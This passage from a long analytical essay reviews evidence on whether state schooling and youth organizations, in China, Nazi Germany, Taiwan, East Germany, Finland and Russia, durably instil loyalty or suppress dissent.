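The strong claim requires *e* to be almost exactly zero. If *d* is 0.1, *e* must be less than about one in eleven million to keep the long-run average below one disaffected person in a cohort of ten million. The weak claim requires only a reduction. An AI tutor that took the place of evenings with parents would mainly lower *d*. Lowering *e* would require something that still influenced the pupil years later, when her factory closed or her brother came home wounded.

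### Networks, elites and changing doctrine

The two probabilities are unlikely to be independent, and a single number for *e* leaves out several things that could change it. Taking children away from doubtful parents would lower *d*, but it might appal the parents' loyal neighbours and so raise *e*. Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues (2011) found a related effect in a model of ethnic minorities, where more harassment made an oppositional culture more likely to emerge. *Economics of cultural change* (2025) treats switching in early adulthood as a choice that depends partly on how open parents have made their children to new values and on the stigma of leaving the group.

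Who knows whom also matters, but the equation leaves it out. The result is the same whether disaffected people are scattered across a country or live together in one mining town, where they could support one another and teach one another's children. In the model by Bisin, Patacchini and colleagues, a minority culture can survive constant exposure to majority role models if the two groups' role models are separate enough. The extension assumes that the state has abolished this separation, which no real state has done completely.

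These equations count every adult equally, so a disaffected general has the same weight as a disaffected farmhand, but Caplan's argument about succession depends on the difference between them. Bisin and Verdier's 2023 survey describes work by Jean-Paul Carvalho and Michael Sacks in which the more active members of a community have more prestige and therefore more influence over what others learn. In that work, a leader can start with a small, extreme club and use it to radicalize the whole community, unless rival clubs compete for members.

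Finally, the model treats loyalty as a fixed set of values, but rulers revise their doctrines. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), a review of research on cultural evolution, reports Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's finding that cultures change slowly when values pass mainly from parent to child, and faster when one source teaches many people. A state that supplies all outside influence can therefore spread a revision quickly, including one that later rulers regret. People who sincerely learned the previous version may then oppose the state because they still believe it. In March 1956, after Khrushchev denounced Stalin, students in Tbilisi demonstrated in Stalin's defence, and Soviet troops fired on the crowds.

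## What state school curricula have changed in students' beliefs

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2021) studied 109 countries over two centuries and found that state-controlled primary schooling generally began about a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that democratized, most people already had access to a primary school beforehand. Rulers therefore had their own reasons to educate the poor. Paglayan (2022) argues that fear of disorder was a powerful one. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled "to teach obedience and respect for authority".

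Governments had other motives for schooling too. Tetteh and Edgell (2024), in *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies*, point out that schools also supply skilled workers and better soldiers, and that several African governments made primary school universal in the 1990s because it won them votes. Even if obedience was a main purpose, it is hard to tell whether schools produced it. New curricula usually arrive together with a new government, a war or an economic upheaval, and any of these could change what young people think.

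### New politics textbooks in China

A Chinese reform came close to a natural experiment because pupils one year apart at the same school could learn different versions of Chinese politics. The government introduced new textbooks for the last three years of secondary school, with the stated aim of giving pupils a correct view of the world. The first four provinces adopted them in 2004 and the last five in 2010, leaving out only Shanghai. Pupils who had begun with the old books kept them until they graduated, and their university entrance exam covered the old material.

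*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared the old and new Chinese politics textbooks. The word "democracy" appeared 11 times in the old books and 282 times in the new ones, and "election" went from 2 to 120. "Market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The new books taught that Chinese citizens take part in politics in an orderly way, meaning under the Party's leadership, and that unregulated markets cause waste and inequality.

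In the spring of 2013 the researchers invited every undergraduate at Peking University to an online survey and received 1,954 completed answers, from students of 29 provinces who had entered secondary school between 2006 and 2009. They estimated the effect of the new books with this equation:

$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta \, \text{New}_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp}$$

Here *y* is the answer of student *i*, from cohort *c* and province *p*. γ accounts for anything a cohort shares across the country, and δ for anything specific to a province. *New* equals 1 if that cohort in that province had the new books and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of the new books, and ε is individual variation. Suppose average trust in officials rises by 0.3 points from one cohort to the next in a province that changed its books, and by 0.1 in a province that did not. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.2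 points.

The table gives the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' answers vary. Positive numbers are changes in the direction the government wanted. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the books had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below .05. The last column gives the p-value recalculated on the more cautious assumption that students from the same province may resemble one another even if they are in different cohorts.

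| Outcome | Effect of new textbooks | p-value | Cautious p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | .006 | .062 |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | .015 | .048 |
| Belief that China is democratic | 0.21 | .004 | .030 |
| Doubts about unrestrained democracy | 0.16 | .067 | .190 |
| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | .034 | .074 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | 0.06 | .401 | .550 |
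| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | .510 | .568 |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 | .104 | .166 |
| Political activity | 0.08 | .376 | .480 |
| Staying out of stocks and bonds | 0.21 | .006 | .054 |

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were warier of markets. The change appeared abruptly with the first cohort to use the books, and it was about as large among students who had left school several years earlier as among recent leavers. Trust in banks, foreign investors, NGOs and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting. When significance is calculated more cautiously, three of the five statistically significant results narrowly miss the usual threshold, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

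The new curriculum failed to change some attitudes as intended. Students' environmental attitudes moved in the opposite direction, though the change could be chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. The new textbooks also gave the subject little space, but that does not explain the result for identity. References to the "Chinese ethnic group" rose from 1 to 100, yet students' sense of who they were barely changed.

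Political behaviour did not change measurably either. Tetteh and Edgell cite the Chinese research as evidence that the curriculum raised participation in communist organizations, but Party membership rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. Undergraduates have few chances to act politically, and the youngest had never been able to vote in a local election, so the Chinese research also used the Asian Barometer, which surveys a wider and older population. Among its educated Chinese respondents, those with more trust in local officials were less likely to have joined a demonstration or refused to pay a tax. If trust has the same connection with behaviour among the Peking students, the new books would make them 15 to 20 percent less likely to do either. That assumption is very uncertain, because people who trust officials may differ in many other ways from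 those who do not.

### How large the effect was, and on whom

In a column for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers compared the curriculum's influence with that of a political family. Studying the new books moved students' belief that China is democratic by about 25 percent of a standard deviation, while having parents in the Communist Party was associated with a difference of only 10 percent. The 25 percent figure comes from a 2014 draft. The final estimate is 21 percent, which would still be about twice the difference associated with having parents in the Party.

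The comparison somewhat overstates the school's influence relative to the family's. About 54 percent of these students had Party-member parents, and many people join the Party for their careers, so membership is a poor measure of what parents believed or said at home. A better measure might have shown a stronger family influence.

Another measure of the effect is the persuasion rate, the share of people without the desired view who adopt it after exposure. The column reported a rate of around 20 percent. In the final paper, the median across all the questions was 8 percent, though more than a quarter of them had rates above 20 percent. Earlier research estimated a rate of 3 to 8 percent for Fox News, so a textbook's persuasion rate is at least comparable to that of a partisan television channel.

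If trust in the government follows a bell curve and every student moves 0.25 standard deviations toward trust, a group of extreme doubters that made up 10 percent of students would shrink to about 6 percent, and one that made up 1 percent would shrink to about half a percent. This rough illustration shows why the result supports the weak claim but gives little support to the strong one. The result also understates what schools can do, because the Party produced both the old and new textbooks. The study measures the effect of rewriting the doctrine, and all the students in the sample had grown up with some version of it.

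Peking University students are unusual, and it is hard to say which way this biases the estimate. They got in by mastering this kind of material, so they may have absorbed more of it than others. But the university also has a reputation for liberal and critical students, who should be harder to persuade. Political attitudes differed with parents' Party membership and students' use of foreign media, but the new textbooks had much the same effect in each group. An elite sample is an advantage for Caplan's argument about succession, since future officials are more likely to come from Peking University than from a village school.

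The response rate was only 18.6 percent. A year later, the researchers approached 446 students with paper questionnaires, and 347 filled them in. The estimates for trust, honesty in government and markets were close to the original ones, but the estimate for doubts about democracy went in the opposite direction. With so few students, none of these estimates was precise enough to be conclusive on its own.

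### Did the students mean it?

The new textbooks may have taught students a new set of safe answers without changing what they believed. Fear of the authorities might also lead students to praise local officials whatever they think of them, but that fear would affect both cohorts, so it would largely cancel out in the comparison.

Several findings count against the idea that students merely gave the answers they had learned were correct. Their answers were spread over the whole scale, whereas students repeating a learned answer would probably have clustered on it. On trust in local government, 65 percent chose 3 or lower out of 5. The most common answer was 3 under both curricula, but the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points with the new books. Students who disliked taking risks had more reason to give a safe answer, but the effect on them was not significantly different.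 Politics counted heavily in the entrance exam for humanities students, but science students, who took a less important test, also shifted their views of officials and of Chinese democracy.

Given these checks, insincerity is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the researchers encouraged frankness partly by leaving out dangerous subjects, including opinions of the Communist Party, criticism of its leaders and multi-party elections. None of the questions measured disaffection directly, so a student could trust the police more than her older sister does and still think the Party should face an election.

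Haifeng Huang (2015) found that Chinese university students who were more familiar with the government's propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent. This suggests that political education can discourage dissent without increasing support for the government. However, Huang compared students who knew more of the propaganda with those who knew less, which is weaker evidence of cause than a study of a staggered reform.

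### What children already heard at home

Nazi schools attempted a more violent change than the new Chinese books, which adjusted a familiar doctrine. The effects of Nazi schooling were still visible half a century after the regime fell. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which a sample of Germans answered seven questions about Jews. They classed people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

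About 4 percent of the whole sample met the definition of a committed antisemite, but about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, did. After the researchers allowed for education and other personal differences, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else. The gap was 3.9 points when the comparison included only others born before 1950.

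People born in the 1920s, who spent longer under Nazi instruction, also held more hostile views on average. But the men among them were not unusually likely to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the fanatics died because they had volunteered for units with very high casualties. In places with more antisemitic activity, fewer men of that age survived to answer the survey.

The effect was largest where antisemitism was already established. Between 1890 and 1912, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme won over 40 percent of the vote in some districts in national elections. In the modern surveys, just over 2 percent of people were committed antisemites in the third of districts where these parties had been weakest, compared with nearly 8 percent in the third where they had been strongest. The difference between people who grew up under the Nazis and other Germans was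 also widest in the districts where the parties had been strongest. Local differences in media exposure and in the strength of the Nazi party organization explained much less. Voth told the Associated Press that indoctrination has to be compatible with something people already believe (*Germans who grew up in Nazi era more anti-Semitic*, The Forward).

The effect of Nazi schooling is hard to separate from other influences. A boy born in 1931 had Nazi teachers, but he also had the Hitler Youth, air raids, a father at the front and a defeat he may have blamed on others. In the old strongholds, his grandparents may have told him the same things as his teacher. The local pattern is consistent with school and family reinforcing each other, and it suggests that a regime's schooling is less effective when parents reject what it teaches. Even in the cohort with the most committed antisemites, about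 90 percent of those who answered did not meet the definition of a committed antisemite, though many held milder prejudices.

Taiwan offers a cleaner comparison. Its government lifted martial law in 1987, and the education ministry quickly removed most of the ideological content from schools. *Good bye Chiang Kai-shek?* (Bai and Li, 2020) compares people born a few days apart, on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. Those born before the cut-off started a year sooner and so got an extra year of the old teaching. Among about 2,000 survey respondents, each additional year made people less active in politics and more likely to vote for the Kuomintang, the party that had ruled under martial law. It also made them less likely to call themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese.

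Schooling therefore changed students' identity in Taiwan, unlike in the Chinese reform. This is possibly because Taiwanese schoolchildren could choose between two identities, whereas most Peking University students already thought of themselves as Chinese, so their identity could shift little. The Kuomintang's advantage among former pupils was still far from complete, since its schools had also taught many of the activists who founded Taiwan's main opposition party in 1986. Economists have used school starting dates in the same way in Poland. *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school* (Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska, 2024) examines work and education after the state removed indoctrination from lessons there. Other researchers have traced the effects of communist schooling in East Germany and military rule in Chile.

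### Marxist history lessons in Finland

Children may also reject what a school tells them, and people often cite an experiment in Pirkkala, a municipality in southern Finland, as an example. Between 1973 and 1975, its fifth-graders learned history from a handout that followed Soviet textbooks. Psychologists at the University of Tampere had planned a five-year trial, but a public outcry ended it after two years.

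Jacobs's *Teaching kids to serve the collective undercuts ambition, achievement* cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the lessons backfired. Pupils took tests at the beginning and end of the year, and many had a more negative opinion of socialism at the end. Jacobs gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, so newspapers, irritated parents or the lessons themselves could have caused the change. The report is weak evidence for a general theory that indoctrination provokes resistance.

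In a working paper, however, the economists Jaakko Meriläinen and Matti Mitrunen (2025) found that the same pupils earned about 10 percent less as adults than a comparison group and had more often chosen socially oriented, poorly paid work such as teaching and care. A follow-up survey also gave tentative evidence that they were more hostile to the market economy. If both accounts are right, the pupils may have disliked socialism as a label while absorbing some of its values.

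Rantala (2025), in *Taloustieteilijät arvioivat marxilaisen koulukokeilun vaikutuksia* (Economists assess the effects of a Marxist school experiment), doubts that a few hours a week with a smudged handout could have changed anyone's career. Pupils criticized the handout, and experts thought it pedagogically inferior. Rantala finds it more likely that class teachers who sympathized with the project carried its ideas into other subjects, and that children copied an adult they admired. On this explanation, the school still had considerable influence, but through the teacher rather than the text. He notes that Meriläinen and Mitrunen did not investigate the teachers' backgrounds.

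We cannot infer much about a closed society from either version, because Pirkkala's children lived in a democracy with a free press and the adults around them were arguing loudly about the lessons. Propaganda also tends to work better when the audience does not notice it, and a special handout on the class struggle is easy to notice. Authorities in communist Poland therefore wanted textbook authors to spread political messages throughout the whole book. North Korean books on morals teach children how to talk on the telephone and obey traffic signals alongside the cult of the Kims, and a child who finds the traffic advice sound has less reason to suspect the rest.

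### Indoctrination and protest across countries

Finding out whether regimes that indoctrinate more face less opposition requires comparable measurements from many countries, which nobody had until recently. Anja Neundorf and colleagues (2024) provided them for 160 countries from 1945 onwards. Experts on each country scored how far the state centralized the curriculum, how much political teaching it contained, whether that teaching promoted one coherent ideology, and how tightly the state controlled the teachers. Neundorf and colleagues do not limit indoctrination to dictatorships, so their scores can cover democracies too.

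The scores measure what researchers call indoctrination potential. A country with a single approved history book and obedient teachers gets a high score even if its pupils ignore the lessons. The dataset is therefore useful for studying the effects of attempts to indoctrinate, but it cannot show on its own that anyone was convinced.

Tetteh and Edgell compared measures of indoctrination in education with records of protest in autocracies between 1950 and 2019. Where the potential for indoctrination was higher, there was less mass mobilization overall and less mobilization for democracy. Movements that aimed to replace the whole regime were also less likely. Demonstrations in favour of autocracy were more common, though the evidence for this was weaker.

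Tetteh and Edgell describe three ways in which schooling could have this effect. Pupils may believe what they learn. They may disbelieve it but think everyone else believes it, and so see no point in protesting alone. Or they may take the propaganda as proof of the state's power and stay quiet. Disaffection becomes rarer only in the first case. The other two produce preference falsification, which can collapse suddenly. Tetteh and Edgell did not test the three explanations directly, and attendance at a pro-government rally does not distinguish them, since the government may have ordered people to go.

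The results are associations, so indoctrination may not have caused the lower level of protest. A state that can get the same textbook into every village can usually police every village too, and the policing could be what deters protest. A weakening regime may also lose control of its teachers just as protests begin, which would produce the same pattern without any change in pupils' beliefs. In Paglayan's Chilean case, however, the rebellion came first and the schools followed. If that sequence is common, the results would tend to understate any calming effect of indoctrination.

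### Can a regime educate people without teaching them to object?

People have long thought that schools undermine dictators. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1960 that a high level of education is close to a necessary condition for democracy. Educated people can read about what the government is doing, have the skills to organize, and often have jobs that leave them time for politics. Later researchers have found more peaceful anti-government protest in countries with more education. This matters because nonviolent campaigns against a regime have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, as Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found.

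Data on average years of schooling give the argument mixed support. In 2023, adults and older teenagers had spent about 9.5 years in education in democracies and 6.3 in autocracies. But the most authoritarian countries educate their people for longer than regimes in the middle of the range do. The average was 11.7 years in Kazakhstan and 10.3 in Cuba, both more than in the typical democracy. Wealth also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since rich countries can afford more schools and are more often democratic.

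A randomized experiment in Kenya provides better evidence of causation. Willa Friedman and colleagues (2011) studied a scholarship programme that raised girls' test scores and kept more of them in secondary school. The young women from the programme's schools knew more about politics, were less willing to accept political authority, and were more likely to regard political violence as legitimate. They were not more inclined to vote or take part in their communities.

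The Kenyan and Chinese findings are compatible, because the Kenyan programme changed how much education girls received, while the Chinese reform changed the content of textbooks but not the number of years of schooling. An autocrat can therefore hope to build schools for the economy and use the curriculum to offset the political risk. The Peking University results suggest that a curriculum can do this to some degree, but none of this research shows that the effect is large enough to cancel what people gain by learning to read, calculate and argue.

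Belarusians get 10.2 years of schooling on average. When Alexander Lukashenko claimed another election victory in August 2020, hundreds of thousands of them protested. He had held office for 26 years, so the protesters in their twenties had done all their schooling under him. He kept power by having his security forces arrest thousands of protesters.

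## Youth organizations and outward loyalty

The one-party states of the twentieth century built mass youth organizations to fill children's time outside school with camps, sport, parades and meetings. Nearly everyone joined. It is harder to know how many members believed what they recited. Some of the best evidence comes from surveys that the East German government kept secret.

### Why nearly everyone joined

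The Hitler Youth had about 100,000 members when Hitler came to power in January 1933 and more than two million by the end of that year, partly because it absorbed or replaced rival youth groups. By the end of 1938 it had about seven million, roughly three quarters of Germans aged 10 to 18. Service became compulsory in March 1939.

Soviet children entered the Pioneers at about nine, often as a whole class, and could join the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, at 14. The Komsomol had around 40 million members in the early 1980s. East Germany's equivalent, the Free German Youth (FDJ), took members from age 14 and had about 2.3 million in the same decade, most of the age group.

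FDJ membership was officially voluntary, but refusing it could damage a young person's prospects. Bisky et al. (1978) surveyed about 2,300 young East Germans and found that only 3 percent of apprentices and university students were outside the FDJ, compared with 22 percent of young workers. These figures describe only the sample, but the gap makes sense because workers had finished their training and had less to lose. Among the students, 58 percent held some post in the organization. According to Michael Hofmann, who has written on East German generations, such posts offered the first cohort raised under socialism modest social advancement. Later cohorts tolerated the FDJ because hardly anyone else organized young people's leisure, and few of them wanted to be its secretary.

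Children also put pressure on one another. A child who stayed out of the Pioneers might be the only one in class without a red neckerchief, and a Pioneer group could hold a meeting about a classmate's behaviour. Soviet authorities held up Pavlik Morozov, a boy said to have denounced his father, as a model for other children.

These organizations took some of children's time away from families and churches. Hitler Youth leaders often scheduled activities for Sunday mornings. From 1955, East Germany offered 14-year-olds the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ritual modeled on Protestant confirmation and held at the same age, with a pledge to socialism. Fewer than a fifth took it in the first year, but about four fifths did in 1959, by which time families knew that refusing could keep a child out of upper secondary school.

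### The Leipzig surveys

The Central Institute for Youth Research (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung) in Leipzig ran more than 400 studies of young East Germans from 1966 onwards. Participants filled in anonymous questionnaires in groups. The samples were not representative of the country, and the institute could not publish its findings on political attitudes until the autumn of 1989. A restricted report (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung, 1977) listed the basic convictions the institute was looking for, including pride in being an East German citizen, certainty that socialism would win worldwide, and complete personal identification with Marxism-Leninism.

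The table shows the percentage of respondents who identified strongly with the East German state. Until 1979 the institute asked whether people were proud to be citizens of "our socialist state". From 1983 it asked whether they felt closely attached to the country, so the apparent recovery between 1979 and 1983 may only reflect the new wording.

| Survey | Apprentices | Young workers | Students |
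|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 41 | 37 | 43 |
| 1975 | 57 | 53 | 66 |
| 1979 | 40 | 38 | 51 |
| 1983 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| 1985 | 51 | 57 | 70 |
| 1986 | 48 | 46 | 68 |
| May 1988 | 28 | 32 | 52 |
| October 1988 | 18 | 19 | – |
| February 1989 | – | – | 34 |

The share of apprentices who reported strong attachment fell from 51 to 18 percent in about three years, on a survey question whose wording stayed the same. The FDJ was still a mass organization at the end of that period, so its membership rolls did not show the change. Students turned away later than apprentices and workers did. Universities had selected students partly for their politics, and students saw less of the country's factories.

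Belief in the doctrine had faded earlier. In 1985, when the institute's apprentice sample was all male, only 14 percent of apprentices identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism, and 46 percent identified with it hardly or not at all. The institute's researchers concluded that young people learned the official teachings at school and in FDJ study sessions and repeated them in examinations, but seldom thought about them. Only 6 percent of apprentices rejected the East German state itself that year. The difference is some evidence that they answered honestly, since an apprentice who was afraid to reject the state would also have hidden his doubts about Marxism-Leninism.

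Even so, the early figures probably overstate loyalty, and part of the later fall may come from people becoming less afraid to answer frankly, though this can hardly explain all of it. The share of apprentices who were fully convinced that socialism would prevail throughout the world fell from half in 1984 to 10 percent in May 1988. Among young members of the ruling party, the share who identified strongly with it fell from 81 percent in 1986 to 48 percent in the spring of 1989.

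The share of apprentices who described themselves as atheists hardly changed between 1970 (67 percent) and 1989 (65 percent), although their attachment to the state that had promoted atheism had collapsed. A regime can evidently make a lasting change to what a population believes and still lose its loyalty. One possible reason is that shortages and the news from Moscow tested apprentices' views about socialism every week, while nothing in their working lives tested their views about God.

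### Reciting without attending to the meaning

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, describes a similar separation in the Soviet Union in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006). Stalin was the final judge of what was ideologically correct, and he publicly corrected other people's language. Nobody took over that role after his death, so officials protected themselves by copying phrases from earlier speeches, and the official language became increasingly fixed. A Komsomol secretary could assemble a report largely from old ones.

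Yurchak distinguishes what a statement describes from what making it accomplishes. When the chairman of a Komsomol meeting asked who was in favour, members raised their hands, sometimes without having listened to the resolution. The vote allowed the meeting to end, kept the local organization out of trouble, and confirmed that they were ordinary members who could be left alone, but it did not express their opinion of the resolution. The same people might then spend the evening on rock music or ancient history, or organize Komsomol activities they thought worthwhile.

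Yurchak does not think that Soviet citizens who showed outward loyalty were lying. Many took equality, friendship and education seriously as socialist values but ignored the speeches in which officials praised those values. On this account, someone could be neither a believer nor a dissident, and could assume the Soviet system would last forever without feeling much loyalty to it. Yurchak's evidence comes from interviews, letters and diaries, mostly of educated people in cities, so it is a better guide to how such a life worked than to how many people lived it.

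### Why rulers misjudge their support

The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term preference falsification, puts more weight on concealment. People who fear the consequences of honesty will wave flags at rallies and give the approved answers in surveys. Their pretence also misleads other dissenters, who see a crowd of apparent supporters and conclude that they are nearly alone.

Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) shows how quickly this can change, using an example of ten citizens who each have a threshold for joining a protest. One will protest whatever happens. Two will join once 20 percent of the population is protesting, and the rest need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person protests, which makes 10 percent, and nobody follows. Suppose one of the two who needed 20 percent becomes slightly angrier and now needs only 10. She joins, which brings in the next person,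 and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Surveys of private opinion before and after her change would have found almost no difference.

In early 1990 pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year before the peaceful revolution, they had expected it. Five percent said yes without qualification, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

A government has the same difficulty, since the fear that keeps its critics quiet also keeps information from it. As early as 1960–61, the SED, East Germany's ruling party, complained in a document that apprentices often concealed their opinions and partly feigned agreement to get good marks. The Leipzig institute, which the regime funded, overcame some of this with anonymous questionnaires and gathered good evidence of disaffection among the young, but its findings still had to reach the leaders and be believed. In November 1988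 its director told Egon Krenz, a senior party leader who had once run the FDJ, that a period of cultural upheaval was beginning, in a memo titled *Some Reflections on Mental and Cultural Processes in the GDR* (Friedrich, 1988). The German text of the memo (German History in Documents and Images, 1988) also contains a complaint that people were still embellishing reports to their superiors and passing on information selectively.

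### Ritual as a display of strength

The political scientist Lisa Wedeen argues in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) that empty rituals can be useful to a regime without persuading anyone, whereas in Kuran's account they look like a weakness. She studied Syria under Hafez al-Assad, where official praise included calling him the country's "premier pharmacist". Syrians did not believe this, but the government required only that they act as if they did. Each person who repeated the absurd claim showed others that the state could make people say it, and became slightly complicit in the system.

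Haifeng Huang has a related theory that propaganda signals a government's strength. A weak government lacks the resources to put its slogans in every classroom and make everyone study them, so a government that does this shows that it also has the resources to crush opposition. This would explain why the Chinese students who knew the propaganda better were less willing to dissent but no more satisfied with the government. In a later experiment, he found that crude propaganda lowered Chinese citizens' opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest.

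The two accounts are compatible. Rituals can keep Kuran's thresholds high while the state looks strong, but they lose that effect once it looks weak, as it did in Leipzig in October 1989, when the security forces let a crowd of about 70,000 march. This temporary effect may satisfy a regime that only needs to prevent protests, but it doesn't support the strong claim.

### Russia since 2022

Russian schools now begin the week by raising the flag and singing the anthem, then teach a state-scripted lesson called "Conversations about Important Things". The government introduced the lessons in September 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, and they cover patriotism, family traditions, public holidays and current events. They reached kindergartens in 2025. About a tenth of the kindergarten course deals with the war and other military subjects, according to The Insider's *Brainwashing 101*.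 In 2022 the government also founded the Movement of the First, a national organization for children and young people that many Russians compare to the Pioneers. The Youth Army (Yunarmiya), a military-patriotic movement, has existed since 2016.

The fullest account of these changes is *Education in Russian Schools, 2022–2025*, by anonymous experts inside Russia. They interviewed and surveyed teachers, questioned parents, and analysed social media posts, laws and ministry documents. Re:Russia's *The School of Military Putinism* (2025) published long extracts from it. The "Conversations" are formally extracurricular and outside the federal curriculum, but officials press head teachers to hold them, and some parents who kept their children away have faced threats of legal penalties. Around 90 percent of parents said their children attended mandatory extracurricular sessions.

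Attendance is therefore close to universal, as it was in the FDJ. Some of the teachers welcome the new emphasis. One, a 50-year-old man from the Sverdlovsk region, said it was wonderful that patriotic education had become compulsory, after a generation whose only dream was to leave Russia. Others described exhibitions held mainly so that someone could photograph them and send in a report. Russia.Post's *Russian Schools After 2022* (2025), a summary of the study, leaves open how deeply the doctrine will take root among the young.

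Hope and Milidia (2026) describe this evasion in more detail, using interviews with ten history and social studies teachers in late 2024. At one elite school, staff buy the approved history textbook, keep it in the basement and teach from other books. Lesson plans cite the approved text page by page in case an inspector comes, but education officials mostly want numbers and completed checklists. One teacher tells pupils what to write in the state examination and then tells them to forget it. Only critical teachers agreed to take part, so the interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Hope and Milidia think most opposition-minded teachers lack the protection of like-minded colleagues.

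This kind of evasion depends on adults who disagree with what they have to teach. Replacing them with an AI tutor would remove the people who now weaken the regime's message, though pupils might still learn to hide their views from the tutor.

Hope and Milidia do not assume that quiet resistance weakens the state. Pupils who learn to separate what they write from what they think avoid punishment, but they also get used to a country where people do not say what they believe. Between 2014 and 2016, pupils at the elite school often asked teachers for their political opinions. Now they ask what a "hybrid regime" is, without naming Putin.

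Some commentators go further and claim that the lessons are making young Russians cynical. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin's Degradation of Education Increasing Cynicism Among Young Russians* attributes this to the anonymous study, but its most direct evidence is an interview with one anti-war teacher, Olga, who thinks pupils learn from their teachers' behaviour that "we simply must fake it". She may be right about her own school, but she has not measured what pupils think. A child who sees a teacher teaching without conviction could also conclude that politics is boring and leave it to the government.

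A 2025 state survey questioned 43,380 eighth- and tenth-grade pupils at 430 schools. Demidova (2026), in *Воспитательный потенциал образовательных организаций* (The educational potential of schools), reports that members of the Movement of the First averaged 81.8 on an index of approved values, which include attachment to Russia, family and work. Pupils outside the movement averaged 74.0. In the same presentation, Demidova credits the Youth Army with reducing extremism, because fewer pupils accepted extremist ideas in schools where more pupils belonged to it.

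Neither comparison shows that the organizations changed anyone. Members' parents were also more involved with the school, so the movement may attract children who already held these values or were keen to please. Pupils also had reason to be careful with their answers. Amnesty International (2026) reports that Russian authorities encourage and instruct schools to keep files on pupils' opinions, sympathies and social contacts, and to report unwanted behaviour to law enforcement.

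In Demidova's data on pupil councils, pupils scored about 4 points higher on the values index where school administrators said that a council was active than where they said there was none. The gap was about 13 points when pupils themselves judged whether the council was active. The presentation concludes that councils work if they are more than a formality. But contented pupils may simply give favourable answers about everything, including their councils and their country.

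## Whether taught beliefs survive adult experience

A pupil who sincerely believes her civics lessons at 15 has decades to find out whether they were true. Some people hide their real views under a dictatorship (preference falsification), which distorts surveys, so researchers have mostly studied countries where the regime has fallen and the teaching has stopped. This biases the evidence, because regimes that fell had usually failed at something, and nobody knows what their citizens would think now if those regimes had survived.

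### What East Germans still wanted from the state

The Allies divided Germany in 1945 along lines that had nothing to do with what Germans believed, and the two halves reunited in 1990. West Germans' views therefore show roughly what East Germans might have thought without communism. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln 2006, final version 2007) used a survey that asked who should provide financial security in five situations, including unemployment, illness and old age. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that this was mostly or entirely the state's job.

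Self-interest explained some of the gap, about a quarter of which disappeared once Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for the public money flowing to the poorer eastern states. The remaining gap was larger among people who had lived under communism for longer. Among those born after 1975, East Germans were only 3 to 11 points more in favour of the state than West Germans, but among those born in 1930 or earlier the difference was 21 to 49 points.

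By 2002, the overall gap between East and West Germans' views had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points, and about two thirds of that decline came from individuals changing their minds. At that pace, the gap would have closed within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017 and found that individuals had, on average, stopped converging after 2002. East and West Germans were on course to agree about unemployment by 2025, but agreement about care for the sick would take another 98 years. A linear projection that long is unreliable, but the original estimate was clearly too optimistic. West Germans had also come to want more from the state in all five situations, so East Germans were not simply adopting Western views. Even people born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, favoured state provision more if their parents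 came from the East, wherever they now lived.

Critics object that the two halves of Germany already differed before 1945, and that about three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, perhaps including those who most disliked an intrusive state. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap grows with time spent under communism. They add that individual East Germans changed their views after 1990, which would not have happened if the gap only reflected who had stayed. This second reply is weaker now that those changes have stalled.

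### Years lived under communism

Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014), in *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, looked for the same pattern in 14 formerly communist countries, using surveys from 1990–92 and 1998–2001. People who had lived under communism longer should be more hostile to democracy and capitalism if the regimes had indoctrinated them, and friendlier if the regimes had repelled them. They counted each person's years under communism from the age of six. They could separate the effect of those years from the effect of age because communism began and ended at different times in different countries.

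People with longer exposure generally supported both democracy and capitalism less. Thirty additional years were associated with support for democracy that was half a standard deviation lower, though the effect was about 60 percent smaller among people surveyed in the same country and year. The table gives the more cautious estimates from these same-country, same-year comparisons, as the change in each index per year of exposure. An asterisk means a p-value below .01. The indexes use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

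| Years lived under communism | Support for democracy | Support for capitalism |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 6 to 17 | −.007* | −.005* |
| Aged 18 or over | .000 | −.003 |
| Under Stalinism | −.003 | −.004 |
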